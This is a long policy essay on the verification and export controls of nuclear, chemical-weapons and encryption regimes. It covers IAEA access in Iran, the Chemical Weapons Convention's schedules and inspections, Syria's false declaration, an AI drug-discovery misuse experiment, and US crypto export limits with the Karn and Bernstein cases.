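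On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors. They returned to many of the undamaged sites in the autumn, according to a statement to the board by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). A second round of American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted their work again.

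The agency has seen little since. In June 2026, Grossi expected inspectors to reach the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). They had not done so by November. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report cited in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

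Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. A government that expects more air strikes does have a reason to hide its uranium from everyone, including inspectors, though Western governments call this stonewalling. Inspectors measured the stockpile almost to the kilogram for as long as Iran let them in. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and left no one able to verify what had happened to the uranium.

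### Why so few countries built the bomb

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to controls.

One explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons is that fissile material is scarce. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* attributes the slow spread mainly to supply. By its count, two countries built a bomb in the late Cold War, and between then and 2014 one acquired nuclear weapons and one gave them up. The study deliberately leaves aside why countries want the bomb, so its totals cannot show how many would have built one if materials had been easier to get. Scarcity is a more convincing explanation for why no terrorist group has a bomb. Such a group might find a design, but it would struggle to hide or pay for a reactor or an enrichment plant.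 This is also why people who want to restrict AI often treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material.

A second explanation concerns skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that it "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People learn it by working with others who have it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argue, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons.

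The physicist Eugene Wigner thought designing the atomic bomb would be so easy that he advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence against this argument, since three beginners produced a workable design without help from experienced designers. But they never had to machine a part or run a plant, where tacit skill should matter most. Frank himself thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but much less understanding. Management also matters, and Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes institutions that can run a large construction project among the requirements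 for a bomb. Libya had money, plans and thousands of parts but never got an enrichment plant working. But every country that built a bomb managed to learn or relearn the skills, so the need for tacit knowledge explains delays better than it explains why most countries never tried.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the main restraint on nuclear proliferation is political. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods, and that a secret plant would be very hard to detect. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he counted 21 programmes and said that technology had stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

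Sources differ slightly on how many countries succeeded alone. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says in the summary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The two figures may measure different things, because a country can use few resources and still get help.

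Most of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, did not build weapons. Kemp suggests that states with good economic and security ties to the United States had more to lose than to gain from a bomb. In the 1970s the United States also directly pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work. Jenkins adds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty value the assurance that their neighbours are not developing nuclear weapons. He counts nine members suspected of secret nuclear work and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. This overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

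Kemp's evidence has limits as well. Some centrifuge programmes began before supplier controls existed, mostly in industrial countries. The countries that worried governments most had a harder time. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* notes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. Kemp can reply that they bought abroad because it was quicker and could eventually have managed alone. He accepts that controls force states to spend time solving problems themselves, keep high-performance centrifuges out of reach and further hinder badly run programmes, such as Libya's and perhaps Iraq's.

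Controls on materials and equipment probably delayed a few determined governments by years, while most others had decided they did not want a bomb. Iran, which gives a rough idea of the length of the delay, bought centrifuge plans and parts in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. But war with Iraq, weak management and a negotiated pause all fell within those nineteen years, and no one has worked out what share of the delay export controls caused.

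## Chemical weapons controls: lists, inspections and the rule on purpose

Nuclear inspectors can track a few materials that hardly anyone handles without a reactor or an enrichment plant. Chemical weapons inspectors have no similarly short list, because ordinary factories make poisonous substances, and the ingredients of worse ones, by the thousand tonnes for use in plastics, pesticides, inks and medicines. A government that banned all these chemicals would close much of its own industry.

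The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, defines the weapons it bans by their purpose and uses lists of chemicals to guide inspections. Its 193 members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and any member that had them was required to declare and destroy them. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks the declarations and sends inspectors.

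### The general purpose criterion

The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose and doesn't name specific chemicals. Its definition covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The "types and quantities" must also fit the purpose, so a state can't justify keeping a hundred tonnes of nerve agent as research. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

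Waterworks use chlorine, and it is on none of the Convention's lists, but the rule on purpose makes a cylinder of it a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a town. Likewise, police may fire tear gas at rioters, but an army that fires the same grenade into a trench breaks the treaty.

The rule is weak because inspectors cannot see a chemical's purpose. By the end of 2024, 137 members had declared stocks of tear gas or similar agents, but they don't have to accept routine inspections of them. The OPCW's head told members in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that his staff therefore could not verify that only police used these agents. By then OPCW laboratories had three times found tear gas in samples that Ukraine had collected along the front. Dutch military intelligence has accused Russia of using gas to drive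 Ukrainian soldiers from their trenches into the open, according to IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025).

### The three schedules

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which give inspectors something they can check. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Members must also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients.

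Each category has one threshold for declaring a site and usually a higher one for inspecting it. The site and inspection numbers below come from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Category | Must declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for a research or medical laboratory | Same | 28 | 11 |
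| Schedule 2 | 1 tonne for most; less for three chemicals | 10 tonnes for most; less for the same three | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes produced | 200 tonnes produced | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing certain elements | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

At that pace, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 plant every five or six years, and a plant in the last category about once in 32 years. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government supports going back to 241.

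### One plant, from purchase to inspection

Suppose a British ink manufacturer buys 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year from a foreign supplier. Thiodiglycol is useful in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas and is listed on Schedule 2. The supplier may need an export licence, depending on its country. If that country were outside the Convention, the purchase would be illegal, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

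Both governments include the shipment in the yearly totals they send to the OPCW, and the two figures should match, but they often don't. Of 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023 that were large enough to declare, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Countries count mixtures, free ports and shipping dates differently, so a mismatch is weak evidence that anyone has diverted a cargo. But mismatches are so common that a real diversion would not stand out.

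Because the manufacturer handles more than one tonne a year, it must also report its own use to the British government, which reports to the OPCW. It must submit its plan for the coming year at least 60 days before that year begins, and the actual figures within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. These duties still apply after a year at or below one tonne if the plant exceeded that amount in any of the previous three years.

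Because the plant handles more than ten tonnes, it is also open to inspection. The OPCW picks Schedule 2 plants partly by risk and gives the government 48 hours' notice. Inspectors may stay up to four days. They tour the plant and compare delivery notes, stocks and production records with the declaration. If 15 tonnes arrived and 13 went into ink, they will want to see the other two. They also look for signs that the plant has made any Schedule 1 chemical. They can take samples, though they did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

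Inspectors mostly find faulty paperwork. In 2024, they recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended that the government concerned add information to its declarations. Three of the plants should not have been on the inspection list.

These thresholds make sense for finding a military programme, which needs many tonnes. They are much less use against a small group.

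### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

Export controls on precursors are older than the Convention. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq built a chemical arsenal with equipment and ingredients from Western companies, often telling them that it was making pesticides. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops. Several governments then restricted precursor exports, but each had its own list, so Iraq's buyers could turn to countries with shorter lists.

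In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, 15 countries began meeting to make their export control lists the same. These meetings became the Australia Group, which now has 42 member states plus the European Union, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is informal and works through its members' own export licences.

Australia Group members license sales of more than 60 precursors, as well as equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and pumps. The Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) marks some entries as absent from the Convention's schedules. The Group can cover these additional chemicals because licensing a sale is much less burdensome than requiring every large user to submit declarations and undergo inspections.

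When one member refuses a licence, it tells the others. A member considering essentially the same sale must first consult the one that refused it. This "no-undercut" practice keeps a buyer from shopping around and reassures exporters that a foreign competitor won't take the order.

The group added a catch-all for unlisted items in 2002. It was the first export control regime to put such a clause in its public guidelines, according to a statement the Acronym Institute reprinted. The clause brought a version of the Convention's rule on purpose into export licensing. The group still had to keep updating its lists. It added a batch of precursors in February 2020 but missed a chemical used to make some of them, and did not agree to control that chemical until 2023, according to the US government's Federal Register.

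China and Russia are not members of the Australia Group. Iran and other developing countries have long objected that the group is a rich countries' cartel, and that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have already promised not to misuse what they buy.

### Traders and front companies

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. He continued until 1988, three years after the Australia Group first met. He bought the chemical from manufacturers in other countries and shipped the drums by indirect routes. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he got out of custody and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the American invasion of 2003.

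A Dutch court convicted van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, including the gassing of the Kurdish town of Halabja, where thousands died. An appeal court raised his sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court later cut it by six months. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. His knowledge of his customer decided the case, as it would under a catch-all. But the verdict came 17 years after Halabja, so it could only punish him and perhaps deter others.

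Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was able to make sarin without importing anything controlled. It recruited trained chemists and set up front companies that bought chemicals and equipment inside Japan. Export licensing did not cover these purchases because they were domestic. The sect's members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. At the time, the Convention was not yet in force and Japan had no law against making sarin.

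Aum struggled with production. It spent millions of dollars on a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly, and the sarin used in the subway attack was impure. This is probably the best evidence that practical skill limits small groups even when they have money, staff and access to materials. But Aum is only one group, and a better-run organisation might avoid many of its mistakes.

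The failure in the Belgian case of 2019 was more ordinary. The controls were adequate on paper, but officials weren't checking shipments. A court in Antwerp convicted three companies and two managers of exporting 96 tonnes of a common industrial alcohol to Syria without licences between 2014 and 2016. The European Union had required a licence since 2013 because the alcohol can be used to make nerve agents. The companies said they didn't know about the rule and that customs had let the shipments through for years. Nobody showed that any of the alcohol went into a weapon.

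### Destroying the stockpiles

The Convention's main achievement is the destruction of the declared arsenals. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the Convention's final deadline. Fourteen countries also declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 of them and converted the rest to peaceful use, under inspection.

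Under the Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on that member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member states vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this is a far stronger power than nuclear inspectors have.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one has to make its accusation openly and may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell. A cheating government could reasonably discount that threat after nearly three decades without a request.

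### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries took away and destroyed. Removing a working arsenal during a civil war was a remarkable result, though it took the threat of US air strikes to make Syria join.

Syria's declaration was false. OPCW staff began raising problems with it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 issues. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. But the staff could only ask questions and visit sites, and 19 of the issues were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

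Attacks also continued. A joint inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations attributed four of them to Syrian government forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal in 2017, so the Convention's members gave the OPCW its own team to identify those responsible. Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria. In 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, about the heaviest penalty they could impose without the Security Council.

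Inspectors learned much more once Syria had a cooperative government. Besides the 26 declared sites, they now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

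Good will has not solved every problem in Syria. In January 2026, inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said a scrapyard had destroyed them a month earlier, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights that July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. By October, however, the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that this could endanger the work.

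Inspection had mixed results in Syria. Within a year, OPCW staff had good reason to think Assad's government was lying, and they documented their doubts publicly in detail. But they could not find the hidden weapons, or stop the government from using chemical weapons, until it lost the civil war.

### New poisons and the limits of lists

Governments can only put a chemical on a schedule once they know about it and agree to name it. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents from the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed their existence in 1992. The Convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only in November 2019, after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. This was the first change to the schedules. Members may have waited partly because a public list shows everyone which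 chemicals to look at.

The change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent, and the OPCW reported that the chemical was not on the new list. Navalny survived but died in prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that he had been killed with a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia rejects the accusation. That toxin is not on any schedule either, but the OPCW's director-general replied to the five governments that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. Such use is therefore illegal even if the chemical is unlisted.

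An experiment with AI made the same gap look much wider. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Fabio Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that a small American drug company ran while preparing a talk for a Swiss government laboratory's conference. The company's model proposed new molecules as possible medicines and penalized those it predicted to be toxic. The researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold for toxicity. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

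No committee could examine 40,000 candidates and add the dangerous ones to a schedule, and a slightly different run would produce others. The general purpose criterion already covers all of them, since anyone who makes one as a weapon breaks the ban. But the experiment is weaker evidence of danger than the number of candidates might imply, because the researchers made none of the molecules and only predicted their toxicity. Some might be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Aum already knew of a suitable poison and had trouble making it.

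The 2022 model could do little more than propose structures. By the end of 2023, *Autonomous Chemical Research with Large Language Models* (Boiko et al.) had described a system built on GPT-4 that could plan chemical reactions and carry them out with laboratory robots. Work like this is more relevant to the practical skills that Aum lacked. The OPCW set up a working group on AI in December 2024. The group's report, available to members by March 2026, covers automated and remote laboratories as well as the prediction of molecular properties. Campaigners want the organisation to move faster. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) called for "proactive measures" under the treaty.

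The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as chemicals, munitions and equipment, so a file of molecular designs is not itself a weapon. Members may not develop chemical weapons or help anyone else to do so, and they must pass laws that apply the same bans to their citizens. A court could therefore punish someone who designed a molecule for use as a weapon, but it would have a hard time punishing a researcher who published the same design as a warning. The rule on purpose covers new chemicals as they are invented, but someone has to prove the purpose, usually after the fact.

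### Why most countries gave up chemical weapons

Armies' lack of interest in chemical weapons probably explains most of the disarmament. Gas drifts with the wind, and trained soldiers with masks can fight through it. A country with nuclear weapons or precise bombs loses little by giving them up. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared tonnage, and their disarmament began before the Convention existed. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and cut their stocks.

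This explanation works less well for weaker armies and for victims without masks. Iraq used gas against Iranian infantry and Kurdish civilians because it was effective, and Assad used it to drive people out of besieged towns. No member of the Convention is known to have used chemical weapons in the Convention's first 15 years, according to *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus, 2022). Syria broke that record, and the reports from Ukraine suggest that even a nuclear power may find gas useful in trench warfare.

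Chemical companies' cooperation made the inspections workable. The companies earned almost nothing from weapons and had reputations to protect. Their American trade association helped design the rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. If the United States had stayed out, American companies would have lost customers, because the treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. There are thousands of plants and at most a few hundred inspectors, so the system depends on companies reporting honestly. Most of its recorded failures involved parties outside this cooperation, such as traders, front companies and a government that lied.

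Inspection had a narrower effect. It let Washington and Moscow each confirm that the other was destroying its weapons, which probably made it easier for both to finish. There is little evidence that routine inspections of industry have stopped a weapons programme, although they may have discouraged governments from hiding one in a commercial plant. Inspectors could document a government's deception but not end it if the government wanted the weapons and kept its own sites closed, as Assad's did.

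## US encryption export rules, 1970s to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s almost all its users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to keep foreigners from getting good encryption. Encryption was harder to control than chemicals because inspectors had no plants to visit or drums to count. An encryption method is mathematics, and a program that uses it may be only a few pages long.

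The government lost its near-monopoly suddenly. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method designed at IBM and modified by the NSA, to protect its own unclassified data, and businesses could use it too. Around the same time, academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. One of the inventors, Whitfield Diffie, later wrote a history of the controls with Susan Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). They write that the government wanted the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy, but failed to get it.

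### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

Officials could already restrict private inventors through the Patent Office's secrecy orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an inventor who disobeys an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Earlier laws had allowed such orders only in wartime or when war seemed close. Congress passed the 1951 Act during the Korean War and let orders last until six months after the end of the national emergency President Truman had declared. The emergency formally continued for decades, so these orders could stay in force without review until March 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

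In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions at the NSA's request. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had developed in their spare time and hoped to sell cheaply. Davida and Nicolai both went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June, after his university protested, and Nicolai's in October.

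Few inventors challenged the orders or received compensation for their losses. The Act entitles them to it, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Defense agencies also argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy.

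The Act could not stop academics from publishing their research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break the arms export rules. Justice Department lawyers undermined that warning in May 1978, when they advised the White House science adviser that requiring a licence to publish such research was unconstitutional.

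The NSA then hoped that a study group set up by the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research. In 1981 the group proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion, which they were free to ignore. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even this voluntary review.

### The 40-bit limit

The government had more success controlling products. The State Department's munitions list included encryption devices and software, so a company needed an individual licence for each foreign sale. It also had to name the final customer, whom a software company selling through shops and resellers often didn't know. Approval could take months. The law on munitions had no foreign availability test, so officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could get an equivalent product from a Swiss company.

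Treating all encryption as a weapon became harder to defend once banks and businesses needed it for their computers. Officials tried to separate civilian from military products by the strength of their encryption, much as a gun law might distinguish a hunting rifle from artillery. Diffie and Landau argue that this distinction doesn't work for encryption, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

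The usual measure of strength is key length in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using two of its methods could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Even then, a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, so encryption that weak was of little use to a company protecting its product plans. The limit also fell short of what the NSA wanted, because the agency's equipment had only a fraction of a second to identify whether an intercepted message was worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that this sorting would become much harder if even a few percent of the world's traffic were weakly encrypted.

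Keys within the limit soon proved easy to break. In a 1997 contest, a student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a few hundred idle university machines, according to FreeS/WAN's *DES is Not Secure*. Later that year DESCHALL, a network of volunteers' computers, found a 56-bit DES key after trying about 52% of the possibilities. At its final speed, the network would have found a 40-bit key in 78 seconds on average, according to Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means*.

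US officials still maintained that breaking a DES message took months and a network of computers worth millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. In July 1998 the group announced that the machine, which cost less than $250,000, had found a DES key in 56 hours.

The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, it could have tried all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds, and all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible DES keys in a little over nine days. On average, a search for a DES key would have succeeded halfway through, after about four and a half days. By luck, the foundation found its key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

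| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second | Treatment under the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | Quick approval for some products from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 9 days | Freer export from 1997 for companies that promised key recovery, and for others from September 1998 |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | International limit for uncontrolled mass-market products, agreed in late 1998 |
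| 128 bits | About 120 billion billion years | Generally needed a licence until January 2000 |

The machine could search only for DES keys, so the other times in the table are calculated. They still show why a limit of 40 or 56 bits mattered so much. A foreign government could easily have afforded the foundation's machine, but could not have paid for a search through 128-bit keys at any price.

### Spare keys for the government

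The Clinton administration looked for a way to allow strong encryption while keeping the ability to read it. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a system with 80-bit keys in which federal agencies would hold a copy of every key. Few people wanted it. In the summer of 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended making products containing DES easy to export.

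That autumn the administration offered a compromise. For two years companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key to a message. The policy ended early, in September 1998, when the administration allowed freer export of 56-bit products generally. The foundation's machine had broken DES two months earlier, and customers around the world had already decided they wanted 128 bits.

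In November 1996, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the EAR, the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. The State Department's licensing staff moved with it, and the Justice Department gained a say, so companies expected little to change. The new rules still treated encryption as a special case. Posting an encryption program on the internet was an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Code printed in a book was exempt, although officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read.

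### PGP and the printed page

By then strong encryption had spread abroad. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used 128-bit keys. He gave it away, and someone soon posted it on the internet, where people abroad downloaded it. Federal prosecutors in San Jose, California, investigated Zimmermann for possible illegal export. They dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation.

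Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code, the form of a program that people write and read, in a typeface chosen so that scanners could recognise it. The government did not try to stop the book. It would have been awkward to prosecute Zimmermann for exporting a program that anyone could legally post to Europe in printed form.

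Zimmermann's company later used the same method deliberately. In 1997 it printed the source code of a new version in more than 6,000 pages and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and corrected the text to produce a legal international edition. The foundation published the design of its DES machine only on paper for the same reason, and EFF's *Cracking DES* later noted that volunteers had scanned that book too. A determined group could therefore get around the rule on electronic code with some weeks of tedious work.

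### Foreign products

Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption. In June 1999, a team led from George Washington University published the fullest count at the time, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used methods stronger than DES.

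Some foreign companies advertised that, because of the American rules, buying from the United States meant red tape and possibly weak encryption. Brokat, a German company, built its business by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's web browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues reprinted.

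The survey is good evidence that buyers could find strong encryption abroad, but weaker evidence that the controls made no difference, because the team counted products rather than users. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the work. The team found many products through web searches and judged foreign and American products to be comparable on average.

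A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had warned that some foreign encryption products were less secure than their labels claimed, and found that American software still dominated world markets. The NSA had an interest in that conclusion. A count of foreign products and a study of market share can both be right, but a government trying to read ordinary foreign traffic would care more about market share.

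Later counting has not settled the matter. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 546 foreign products, fewer than the 1999 team had. Foreign encryption had certainly not become scarcer, so the totals must depend heavily on how each team searched and what it counted.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the rules in court as violations of the First Amendment. All three cases centered on source code, which programmers read as text. A computer cannot run it directly, but free software called a compiler turns it into a form that the computer can run, so source code is also close to being a working tool.

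In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the export rules by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said its rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, which had rejected both appeals by June 1995.

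In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list, though he could still consider Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code, but reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because it would help foreigners hide their messages, not because officials disliked the ideas in it. American courts call such a restriction content-neutral and judge it less strictly.

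Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

In January 1997 an appeals court sent *Karn v. United States Department of State* back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia because control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. It did not rule on the constitutional claims. In February 1999 the district court called for a hearing on whether the diskette and the book differed for someone trying to produce a working program. The government loosened its rules less than a year later, and no appeals court decided Karn's free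 speech claim.

Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge got much further. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, the source code and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He exchanged letters with the department for years without establishing exactly what the rules covered, so he sued.

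In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority answered that people also write source code for other people to read, and that a little "direct functionality" did not remove all constitutional protection. They noted that spoken commands would otherwise lose their protection once computers could carry them out.

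The majority then treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint. The Supreme Court allows such licensing only if officials must decide quickly, a court can review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case when it wants to suppress something. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials could refuse any licence that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid that deadline by referring the application to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

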